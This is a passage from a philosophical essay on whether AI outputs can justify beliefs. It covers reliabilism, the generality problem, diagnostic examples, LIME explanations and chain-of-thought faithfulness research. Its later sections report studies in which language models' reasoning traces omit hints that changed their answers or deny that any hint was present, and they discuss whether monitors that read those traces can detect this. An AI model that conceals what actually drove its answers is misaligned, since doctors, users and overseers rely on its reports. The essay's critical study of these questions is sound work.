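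The proposal also allows a reliable process to contain an unreliable system. Ferrario and colleagues describe Jack, a mathematics student who uses a free language model that often makes plausible mistakes. He tests its solutions on special cases and checks them against his textbook, and sometimes it catches a mistake of his. His friend Lloyd has forgotten to do his homework and asks Jack for the answers. Ferrario and colleagues say Lloyd has reasons, though not very strong ones, to accept the answers, because Jack and the model have a stable record of correcting each other.

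But their definition requires only that the process be reliable, whatever Lloyd knows about it. If Lloyd has seen Jack's marked homework from earlier weeks, he has reasons to believe the answers. If he asked Jack only because Jack was sitting nearest, he has no reasons he could give to anyone, even though the record exists. As in the doctor's case, a source can be reliable without a person having reasons to rely on it, and considering the team instead of the system does not change that.

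Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to count the extra work that complementarity requires. They multiply that work by a factor λ, the improvement an institution requires for each unit of work, and subtract the result from the reduction in errors. If our doctor spends five minutes reviewing each of her 1,000 patients, she spends about 83 hours to get four more diagnoses right, or 21 hours for each. A hospital might think that worthwhile for a cancer but not for a rash. In another of their examples, a forensic examiner named Clarice compares voices with the help of a tool that is very accurate within its tested conditions. She and the tool nearly always agree. Each further round of checking delays other cases, and she must document and defend it in court. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that the laboratory should work on keeping the tool within those conditions rather than on making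 slight gains in accuracy.

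## Which cases a reliability figure covers

Clarice's laboratory can keep her voice-comparison tool within its tested conditions only if someone can tell which cases meet them. A hospital has the same problem with a diagnostic system. Suppose it tests the system on 1,000 of its own patients. The system is right about 882 of the 900 patients whose illness looks much as it does in textbooks, or 98%. It is right about 68 of the other 100, who are unusual in some way, such as having lungs scarred by an old infection. Overall it is right about 950 of the 1,000, or 95%. The doctor's next patient has scarred lungs. If she believes the system's diagnosis, she is relying on a process that is right 95% of the time across all patients, and also on one that is right 68% of the time across unusual patients.

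If a process must be right 90% of the time to justify a belief, whether she is justified depends on which of these two descriptions we use. The overall figure also depends on which patients were tested. At a referral clinic where 80% of the patients are unusual, the same system would be right only 74% of the time (0.20 × 98% + 0.80 × 68%).

### The generality problem

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that every process reliabilist faces such a choice and that nobody has a good way to make it. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process in her eyes and brain happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and this process belongs to endlessly many types. Smith is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She is recognizing a maple by the look of its leaves, which is more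 reliable. She is also identifying a tree behind a solid object, which is generally unreliable, although here the object is a pane of glass. Until reliabilists say which type's reliability determines justification, their theory implies nothing about whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution to the generality problem. It must follow a general rule, because otherwise philosophers could pick whichever process type gives the verdict they already favor. Its verdicts about which beliefs are justified must be plausible. And it must explain those verdicts by how reliable the processes are. Sorting all beliefs into two types, those based on adequate evidence and those based on inadequate evidence, would fail the third condition, because the resulting theory would be about evidence rather than reliability.

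Everyday categories such as "a quick glance" are too broad. A glance can justify Smith in believing that there is a tree in the yard, but not in believing that it has exactly 4,000 leaves. Categories can also be too narrow. The doctor could keep narrowing the group from patients with scarred lungs to women with scarred lungs, then to women over 60 whose scars are on the left side, until it contains only her patient. In that group the system is either always right or always wrong. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, reports that Dutant and Olsson found this fault in James Beebe's proposal to divide processes by every factor that changes the probability of a true belief. A belief would then be justified if and only if it was true, so nobody could be justified in believing one of the system's mistakes.

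The problem is also practical. A statistician can infer from 68 correct diagnoses in 100 that the system's success rate for unusual patients is probably between about 58% and 77%. If only five of those 100 patients had scars like this patient's, and the system diagnosed four of them correctly, the range would be 28% to over 99%. The five are more like the doctor's patient, but there are too few of them for her to learn much.

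### Lyons's solution

Lyons uses cognitive psychology to decide how finely to divide mental processes into types. Psychologists distinguish these processes by their algorithms, or step-by-step procedures. For instance, multiplying by remembering a table and multiplying by repeated addition are different algorithms, even when the answers are the same. Lyons adds parameters, which are psychological variables that affect processing in a lawlike way, such as attention, mood, or the contrast of the image on the retina. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if they come from the same algorithm with the same parameter values.

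On this account, recognizing a cat in dim light is a different process from recognizing one in daylight. Recognizing a cat and recognizing a dog in the same light are the same process, assuming the brain uses one mechanism for both. Whether a belief is true has no effect on how the mind arrives at it, so truth is not a parameter, and the types therefore never shrink to single cases.

This rule is principled, but it seems to put the doctor's patient in the wide group. The doctor reads a word on a screen and believes it, and her mind goes through the same steps whether or not the patient has scars. We could apply the rule to the network instead, since Durán and Formanek treat the computer as the reliable process, but the network also performs the same operations on every scan. Lyons counts similarity to a stored template as a parameter in human recognition, so perhaps a scan's similarity to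 the training scans could be a parameter for the network. But psychology has no laws about how that similarity affects this network, so somebody would first have to find them.

Lyons also sets aside a second question, which is where to measure a process's reliability once we have identified the process. A process might yield mostly true beliefs beside some rocks but not a few feet away. For AI systems, this question is at least as hard as the first.

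### Similar cases

A reliabilist could accept the wide type of process but measure its success over fewer cases. Durán cites the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who argues that nobody can say how reliable a process is without a method for choosing the range of cases. The range cannot include every possible input, because hardly any AI system would then be reliable. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested an image classifier that recognized vehicles perfectly in their usual positions. When they rotated the vehicles, it misclassified about 97% of the possible poses and labeled an overturned fire truck a bobsled. Even so, it seems someone could be justified in believing the classifier when it identifies an upright fire truck.

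Buijsman's range consists of cases whose inputs are similar to the actual input and whose outputs are, or should have been, similar in content. The system's success on these cases must also not be an accident. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph shows why this is attractive. Accuracy was about 99% for light-skinned men, but one program was right only 65.3% of the time about dark-skinned women. On Buijsman's account, the same program can justify a belief about a light-skinned man but not one about a dark-skinned woman. The doctor with the scarred patient should likewise rely on a figure close to the 68%.

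The range also has to be reasonably wide and chosen without looking at where the system succeeds. Lyons imagines someone who "multiplies" two numbers by adding them, which gives the right answer for 2 × 2. If the range contained only that problem, adding would be a perfectly reliable way to multiply, but it gives the wrong answer for 2 × 3, a very similar problem.

However, the condition on content strangely lets missed cases lower the reliability figure for a diagnosis the system did give. Suppose the system outputs "sarcoidosis" for 50 of the hospital's 1,000 patients, of whom 40 have it, and misses another 20 who have it. The system gave that output or should have in 70 cases, and it was right in 40 of them, or 57%. But a doctor who sees "sarcoidosis" on the screen has one of the 50 patients, so the chance that the output is right is 80%. The 20 missed patients don't make this diagnosis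 less likely to be true, though they matter to a doctor who sees some other diagnosis and to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system.

### Whether a user can tell which cases are similar

Two scans that look identical to a doctor may differ in ways that change the network's output. Researchers have made a network classify a yellow bus as an ostrich by altering the picture slightly. Two scans that look very different to her may also get the same diagnosis because both have the same clinic's label in the corner. She therefore can't see which cases are similar if "similar" means that the network treats them similarly. She can apply the test if "similar" means what doctors would call similar, but the system's accuracy may vary greatly among patients who all look alike to her.

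An externalist can reply that the doctor doesn't have to apply it. Her belief is justified if the system is usually right about similar patients, whether or not she can pick them out. This position is consistent, but it means that a doctor who has read only the 95% figure can't tell whether her belief about this patient is justified. The modest demand that she have reasons to think the system reliable should therefore require reasons to think it reliable for patients like this one. The overall figure would be a good guide if she knew only that the patient came from the tested population. Once she knows about the scars and has the figure for unusual patients, she has no good reason to use the overall one.

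Designers can sometimes tell users how far to trust each output. AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other molecules, sometimes predicts a neat, compact structure for a part of a protein that has no stable shape. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf 2026) describes how another part of the network scores the probable accuracy of the prediction around each atom. The designers tested these scores on proteins outside the training data to see whether low scores identified the shapeless regions. A biologist can therefore rely on one part of a predicted structure and be wary of another without knowing how the network works. She no longer has to judge similarity by eye, although the scoring component is also opaque and its tests cover a limited range of proteins.

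A user's knowledge also affects how she reads such a score. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt 2026) discusses a robot that helps police search for bombs and might label an object on its operator's screen "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may take this to mean that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more careful. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability belongs to the whole process by which a particular user forms beliefs. If they are right, the developer's accuracy figure for the robot may be correct but still overstate the reliability of the inexperienced officer's beliefs, because she accepts some outputs that a better-informed user would question.

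### One serious error

A high success rate over the right cases may still not be enough to make a system reliable. Suppose a face-matching system identifies 9,999 suspects correctly and then picks out an innocent man, giving it a success rate of 99.99%. Humphreys calls such mistakes statistically insignificant but serious errors, and holds that a single one can give us reason to stop regarding a system as reliable.

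An error can be serious because it is harmful or because it is bizarre. If a face recognition system mistakes an innocent man for a suspect who is his identical twin, the mistake may ruin his life, but it is little evidence about the system's next match. If he looks nothing like the suspect, the mistake suggests that the output depends on something other than faces, which may affect many other matches too. Bizarre errors therefore count against reliability more than their number alone would suggest. Humphreys's objection is strong for bizarre errors and weaker for those that are merely harmful.

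Schmidt and Blatt would instead require a higher success rate for a system to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, similarly argues that when the risk from error is greater, a model must meet a higher standard of testing against the world and be more transparent. A system that is right 99% of the time might then justify a belief about who appears in a holiday photo but not about who committed a murder. It seems simpler to say that the evidence supports both beliefs equally well and that an arrest requires more evidence than a caption. Otherwise a doctor's belief that a patient has sarcoidosis could stop being justified merely because the only available treatment had become more dangerous.

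### Durán's reply

Durán takes Humphreys's objection seriously and answers it by asking which reliability indicator failed. An indicator is inadequate if it supports reliability only in certain circumstances. For example, engineers may have tested a face-matching system thoroughly on uncovered faces, but then a pandemic comes and people put on masks. Durán recommends suspending trust in the system until the masks come off or engineers adapt it, rather than giving up on it altogether. (A test result can stop applying in this way whenever the system or its surroundings change.)

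An indicator is incorrect if it is the wrong sort of evidence, as Durán thinks accuracy was for Wu and Zhang's classifier. A person may keep using an indicator until a better one becomes available that would lead her to give up her belief in the output, and then she must reconsider. As an example of a missing indicator, Durán cites NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' risk of misusing drugs. It wrongly flagged a woman, Kathryn, because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name, and nobody assessing its reliability had considered this possibility. To remedy this, Durán proposes giving more weight to social scrutiny, such as having a physician check the medical history of a patient the system flags.

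These are sensible ways to repair a system, but they are less convincing as a defense of the claim that it was reliable all along. Durán writes that NarxCare was surely reliable "for all other cases, but not for Kathryn". Anyone can make a system look reliable by leaving out the cases it got wrong, and Conee and Feldman rule out this kind of case-by-case choice. A principled description would be that the system was unreliable for people who pick up controlled drugs for their animals. Someone could then find out how many such people there are and how often the system flags them.

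### Running the system again

Durán also distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A stray electrical fault might flip one digit in a computer's memory and produce an absurd result that never recurs. Durán calls this epistemic bad luck and thinks it is no reason to stop regarding the system as reliable. Durán proposes telling the two apart by running the system at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, it is almost certainly systematic.

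One of Durán's own examples is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software failed to convert a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity because the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value the target format could hold. The failure sent the rocket off course, and it destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight.

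A reviewer objected that we can't always run a system again, and gave this launch as the example. Durán responds by treating the launch as a case of an incorrect indicator. But engineers can repeat the calculation without another rocket by giving the software the same velocity, and it will fail every time. The rocket's identical backup unit had already failed in the same way a fraction of a second before the main one. The test therefore correctly identifies the error as systematic.

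The failure also seems to fit Durán's category of inadequate indicators better. The software's record on Ariane 4 was good evidence about flights like Ariane 4's. Durán says that for someone who goes by frequencies, the explosion was a statistically insignificant error in a long record of success. That is true only if the record includes the earlier rocket's flights. Among flights on the new rocket's path, the failure rate was 100%, so including the earlier flights made a failure that was certain on that path look rare.

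The re-running test is less useful for a deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input. Many image classifiers are deterministic once trained. If one misdiagnoses a patient, running it again on the same scan will produce the same mistake. By Durán's test, every such error is systematic, whether the system would be right about every other similar patient or wrong about thousands of them.

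Durán asks only for similar conditions, so the doctor could change the scan slightly, say by brightening it or moving it a few pixels. If the wrong diagnosis disappears, the error is isolated, and if it persists, the fault is broader. This is a better test, but it again raises the question of which scans are similar.

Systems that choose their outputs partly at random, as many language models do, present a different problem. Suppose a model gives the same dangerous answer to a medical question in 10% of runs. A user who sees that answer and reruns the model has a 90% chance of not getting it again, and the error will then look like bad luck. Yet one in ten users who ask the question will get the dangerous answer, and how often this happens matters much more to them than whether the error is random.

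### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare error

Testers can set an upper limit on the rate of serious errors, but establishing a low limit takes many trials. Suppose each trial independently has probability p of a serious error. The probability of no serious errors in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. If testers see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make that result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

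After 1,000 patients without a serious error, the rate could therefore be as high as 3 in 1,000. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 patients. A hospital that sees 20 such patients a day would take more than four years to reach that number. If one serious error occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and testers need about 47,000 patients to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. So anyone who says that a system's serious errors are too rare to matter needs far more evidence than most tests provide.

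The limit also holds only for the mix of patients tested. If 10% of the 30,000 patients are unusual, the limit for those 3,000 is 1 in 1,000. If one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition, the test will include about 30 people with it, and the system could have an error rate of 1 in 10 for that condition and still make no mistakes on those 30.

Trials that are too similar provide less evidence of reliability. A hospital could test a system on 30,000 scans by taking 100 of each of 300 patients. But if the system tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more evidence than 300 independent trials, and the limit is about 1 in 100. Running a deterministic system 30,000 times on one scan provides no more evidence than running it once.

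Sometimes engineers can avoid this by reading the program. Durán points out that formal verification, which uses mathematics to check a program against a precise specification, would have found the fault in Ariane 5. An engineer who knows the largest number a format can hold and the largest velocity the rocket can reach can tell whether the velocity will fit without observing 30,000 launches. A diagnostic network can't be checked this way, because nobody can specify precisely which arrangements of pixels indicate sarcoidosis.

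### Alvarado's three challenges

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three problems for the theory. The first is how warrant, or justification, passes from the properties that lead us to call a system reliable to the beliefs we form by using it. The patient with scarred lungs shows why this can be difficult. Careful testing and a skilled design team are good reasons to trust the system in general, but they may give the doctor little reason to trust its diagnosis of this patient.

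The second challenge, for which Schmidt and Blatt cite Alvarado, is that an artifact's reliability necessarily depends on features inside it. They observe that Durán and Formanek's four sources of reliability lie mostly outside a system's inner workings, and conclude that these sources can reduce the need for transparency but not remove it. The Ariane 5 failure supports this conclusion, since the fault was in the code and the outside evidence was all favorable. A reliabilist can agree that inner features determine a system's reliability and still deny that the user must know about them. The people who build and certify the system are in a different position, because their job is to find faults before users do.

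Alvarado's third challenge, as Rathkopf reports it, is that rigorous work requires knowing how and why a model fails, but nobody can generally trace an error in a deep neural network to the step that caused it. Computational reliabilists must then either require information about the sources of error inside the system, which means confronting its opacity, or admit that their assessments are not good enough for rigorous science.

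Rathkopf replies that scientists should assess the whole workflow around a model rather than the model alone. They don't know which step in AlphaFold 3 produces an invented structure, but they know that invented structures tend to appear in protein regions with no fixed shape, which are usually loose and exposed to their surroundings. The system therefore generates many candidate structures and ranks them, favoring those with more exposed segments and penalizing those in which atoms overlap. The model still invents structures, but fewer reach the user, and she can use the accuracy scores to spot others.

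In another of Rathkopf's examples, the weather system SEEDS typically generates 512 maps of possible weather. Its designers can't rule out that some maps are physically impossible. Forecasters use the whole set to estimate probabilities, so impossible maps do little harm if they are fairly rare and don't all err in the same direction. Forecasters still have to check those estimates against past weather. Past success is a reason to expect future success only if the conditions are relevantly similar, and Rathkopf thinks scientists need background knowledge to judge whether they are.

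This answers the dilemma well when people already know what kinds of mistake to expect, because they can guard against an error without tracing its cause. Rathkopf accepts that such workflows may be impossible where scientists lack mature knowledge of the subject. But even where the knowledge exists, people may not think to apply it, as nearly happened with the pneumonia model discussed earlier.

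### The asthma patients

The pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low risk because they had usually received intensive care. Suppose 5% of the patients with asthma in the records died, compared with 10% of the others, but 20% of those with asthma would have died with ordinary care. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for the patients with asthma is accurate, and testing it on 30,000 more records from the same hospitals would only confirm the figure. Testing it on patients with asthma alone would also confirm it, although testing a group separately is how the hospital discovered the system's weakness with unusual patients.

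A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know what happens to people with asthma who are sent home, but the records contain hardly any such cases. If she used the model to decide, she would send patients with asthma home, and the model's predictions about them would be badly wrong. A randomized trial would reveal the errors, but it would be unethical to withhold intensive care from patients with asthma to test a model.

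Researchers found the danger without looking inside the neural network, which remained opaque. In the 1990s they had trained several kinds of program on the same records, and one of the simpler programs produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk. The researchers inferred that the neural network, which was more accurate, had probably learned the same thing.

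They also needed medical knowledge. The rule correctly described a pattern in the records, so someone who knew nothing about asthma would have had no reason to object to it. A doctor with that knowledge could have found the pattern without reading any model, by changing "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall. If a record has 50 such entries, a program can try all 50 changes in moments and give her the results to review. But pairs of entries would give her 1,225 combinations, and a chest scan has no list of entries to change.

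Looking inside a model is therefore most valuable when people do not know what to test for, because it can reveal patterns nobody had thought of. The researchers could have corrected the network's predictions for patients with asthma, but they could not tell what else it had learned. They decided not to use it on patients and chose a less accurate model that they could read.

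## Whether explanations report how the answer was reached

The researchers who decided against the pneumonia network might have used it if given an accurate report of everything it had learned. Some programs now produce partial reports on opaque systems, and language models write out what looks like their reasoning before they answer. A doctor can use such reports to look for defeaters, but only if they are faithful. If the clinic's label influenced the diagnosis of sarcoidosis but the report doesn't mention the label, she may trust the diagnosis more than she would with no report.

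### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier. LIME divides the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or the patches of a picture. It makes many copies of the input with some parts missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's outputs based on which parts are present, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weights in this formula are the explanation. For example, if a model has diagnosed a patient with flu, the formula might give positive weights to sneezing and headache and a negative weight to the absence of fatigue.

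LIME searches for the simple model g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the opaque model. L is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs of f and g over all the copies, each weighted by π, the copy's closeness to the original. Ω penalizes complexity, for instance by excluding any formula with more than ten parts, because a formula with hundreds of parts might fit better but would be too complex for people to understand.

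The method can expose faults that an accuracy score does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts came from the same collection and contained the same patterns, so the high score was no evidence that the program would work elsewhere.

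But a formula can fit the outputs perfectly without revealing what caused them. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro", which LIME cannot explain by the presence or absence of patches. Suppose the model's score is the share of the photo that is sepia, and LIME hides patches by turning them gray. Hiding a patch lowers the score by that patch's share of the photo, so a formula that weights each patch by its size fits every altered copy. The explanation will highlight the largest patches. If one of them shows an old car, a reader will naturally conclude that the model recognized the car, although it responded only to the color.

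LIME also gives the same explanation for any two programs with the same outputs. For example, two programs might both diagnose sarcoidosis from either a label or enlarged lymph nodes. One looks for the label first and checks the nodes only if there is no label, and the other does the reverse. When a patient has both, the first program bases its diagnosis on the label and the second on the nodes, but comparing inputs and outputs cannot tell the programs apart. This limitation rarely matters to a doctor, because the two programs are right and wrong about the same patients.

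She has more reason to worry about the altered copies. LIME picks them at random, so a second run can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty. The copies are also unlike the scans the classifier was built for. Real chest scans don't have gray squares on them, so the network's response to the copies may be a poor guide to how it responds to real scans.

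### A defense of approximate explanations

LIME's explanations are post hoc, meaning they are produced after the output and from outside the system. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) replies to critics who think such explanations do not help doctors and may harm patients. One critic, Cynthia Rudin, argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model and make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong. This does not follow, because a simpler explanation can leave things out without containing anything false.

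The critics' experimental evidence is stronger. In one study, explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models, which had learned nothing the explanations could report. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations may also fail to reveal when a model relies on a spurious correlation, which is what the doctor most needs to know.

Hatherley and colleagues grant that post-hoc explanations only approximate a system's reasoning, but they think an approximation can still be useful, much as idealized models are useful in science. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. (They also cite evidence that explanations can make doctors more accurate.)

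They seem to concede more than they need to. By the test that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes, such explanations are faithful reports of the system's behavior, even if a doctor learns nothing from them about the calculations inside. But this defense covers only methods that pass this kind of test. A heat map that looks equally convincing for a trained and an untrained network would not help anyone predict the system's behavior.

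Hatherley and colleagues also accept that explaining how a system reached an output does not show that the output is true. They suggest that doctors combine explanations with information about how reliable the system is, who designed it and what its known weaknesses are. This is sensible advice, but Durán calls such information reliability indicators, and a computational reliabilist will say that it provides most of the justification for believing the output.

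### The hint test

A language model writes its reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT), before its answer and uses the trace as input while it generates the answer. Unlike LIME's weights, the trace can therefore help cause the answer, so people may read it as a record of how the model got there. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

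Researchers can test this assumption without looking inside the model. They ask it a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B. They then ask the same question with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably made the difference, because nothing else in the question changed. The researchers then check whether the trace mentions the hint. They leave out cases where the model keeps its original answer, since the hint had no visible effect.

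The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to a forum post titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, and found features that changed the final answer but appeared in none of the traces. Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

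Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint swayed the answer in 10,276 of these. Among those cases, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. Traces least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) and to someone's opinion (53.9%).

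In a hospital, the hint might be a referral letter in which another doctor guesses that the patient has sarcoidosis. Suppose the letter pushes the model toward that diagnosis, but the trace discusses only the lymph nodes and the blood calcium. The doctor reading the trace will think she has two independent opinions, when the model's partly repeats the other doctor's guess, and she will be worse off than if she had known that the model was no help.

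Some traces are false as well as incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" even though a hint had demonstrably affected its answer. Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on the type of hint. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

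Because researchers plant these hints, the results do not show how often traces mislead in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked instead for blatantly illogical steps that models took without acknowledging them. Human reviewers confirmed such steps in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 5 of 114 for the same model in its "thinking" mode, and in 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1. When Claude graded its own work in a separate chat, it marked a step as illogical in all 13 cases, and the study suggests that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also did so in 40 of the other 56 questions, which weakens the evidence for awareness.

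Users often see only the answer and a short explanation, not the reasoning trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized", in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Such words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained such a word, although 93% of its traces did. These figures may overstate how much more often traces mention the hint, because the list included common words like "source" and "pattern", which a trace thousands of words long might well contain for unrelated reasons. Even so, a doctor who wants to know what swayed a model should ask to see the trace.

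### Removing one step at a time

A trace could also be irrelevant to the answer that follows it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested for this by deleting one sentence of the trace at a time and checking whether the model's answer changed. They define the necessity of the steps as the share of deletions that change the answer. They also gave models single sentences on their own to see whether one was enough to produce the answer. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, usually with several hundred questions for each. The table gives the necessity for five models on two of the tasks, deciding whether a film review is positive and solving school mathematics problems.

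| Model | Film reviews | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |

Basu and Chakraborty report that deleting a step from Claude's trace changed its answer less than 2% of the time on 486 medical questions. One eleven-step trace ended in a diagnosis of cholesterol embolization, in which fragments of cholesterol block small blood vessels. Its steps included a mottled rash, kidney injury and a raised count of one type of white blood cell. Claude almost always gives the same answer without a step like the one about the blood count, although a reader would assume that the count helped to decide the diagnosis. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when deleting a step rarely changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't improve accuracy.

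That seems too quick, at least for medicine. Good diagnoses usually rest on several findings that point the same way. If a colleague crossed out the high calcium in the doctor's notes, the doctor would still diagnose sarcoidosis from the biopsy and the nodes. This would not show that her notes were a sham. Basu and Chakraborty's own follow-up experiment supports this reading. They compared reviews containing a single cue with reviews containing conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Claude's necessity rate rose from 3% to 35%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 8% to 28%. The rate therefore depends partly on how much spare evidence a question contains.

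High necessity is not always good either. Deleting one sentence of o4-mini's notes usually changed its verdict on a film review, which is an odd thing to praise. A person whose verdict changed that easily would seem confused. Basu and Chakraborty found that models with high scores on their measure were more likely to accept a user's mistaken suggestions.

Kimi-K2.5's results are the hardest to interpret. It solved 2% of the mathematics problems when it had to answer at once and 96% when it wrote a trace, yet deleting a sentence almost never mattered. Later sentences may have repeated the results of earlier ones, so that each deletion removed little, or the model may have benefited more from the extra computation than from the words. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, cites experiments in which replacing the written steps with meaningless filler preserved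 much of their benefit on some tasks. If Kimi-K2.5 benefited in the same way, it needed the trace to reach its answers, but readers could learn little from the trace about how it reached them.

### Omissions and false reports

A model's score on these tests depends heavily on what researchers count as faithful. In Young's second study, 97.5% of the traces for answers swayed by a professor's opinion contained a word such as "professor" or "expert". In the first study, a language model used as a judge classified only 53.9% of traces as acknowledging hints of this kind. A trace can repeat the professor's opinion while restating the question and never indicate that the opinion affected the answer. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

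Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. They think it counts traces as unfaithful when they are only incomplete, since no short text could list everything that influenced a network. They ran the test on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces failed. They then applied other tests to the failures. In one test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots, and the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one setting. In those cases, the trace had affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

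Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times, because a hint lost to compression in one trace might appear in another. With 16 attempts, Gemma mentioned the professor at least once in almost 90% of cases, while the other two models stayed below 50%. More attempts barely increased mentions of the hint when it was a line of metadata or a pattern of black squares marking the correct options. The researchers interpret the increase for the professor as a sign that the explanations were incomplete, and the lack of one for the other hints as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

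The 90% figure shows that the model can mention the hint, but not how often a single trace does, and a doctor usually reads only one. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would still be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%.

Zaman and Srivastava are nonetheless right that omitting something differs from misreporting it. An omission matters to the doctor if the missing fact would have changed what she did. She loses nothing if the trace doesn't mention that the scan was slightly bright, as long as the brightness has no bearing on whether the diagnosis is right. But if the missing influence would have been a defeater, as the label would be, the omission is serious even when every sentence in the trace is true and every step affected the answer. A test that measures only whether the words influenced the answer cannot detect such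 an omission.

### Tasks that need written steps

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, defends a more relaxed standard. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats the trace as a scratchpad and examines whether a reader can use it to detect what the model is doing. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues gave the answer directly, while others took work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002.

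A trace met the relaxed standard if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step from the clue to the answer. Only three traces plausibly failed this standard in 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing something down. The original hint test has a stricter standard that requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, and by that standard models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

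This is impressive, but the relaxed standard allows some strange reports. In one of METR's illustrations, a trace meets the standard even though it attributes the calculation to a dream. It would show a reader which steps the model took but mislead her about where they came from. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from what steps it took to get there. The doctor needs to know why the model gave its answer if she wants to tell whether it just followed the referral letter.

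The researchers also had another model, o3, judge whether the first one had used a clue. It had the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the others, and it did nearly as well when the clue was so simple that the model needed no written steps to use it. (If only 1 answer in 100 relied on a clue, 10,000 answers would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones, so a single alarm would still be weak evidence.)

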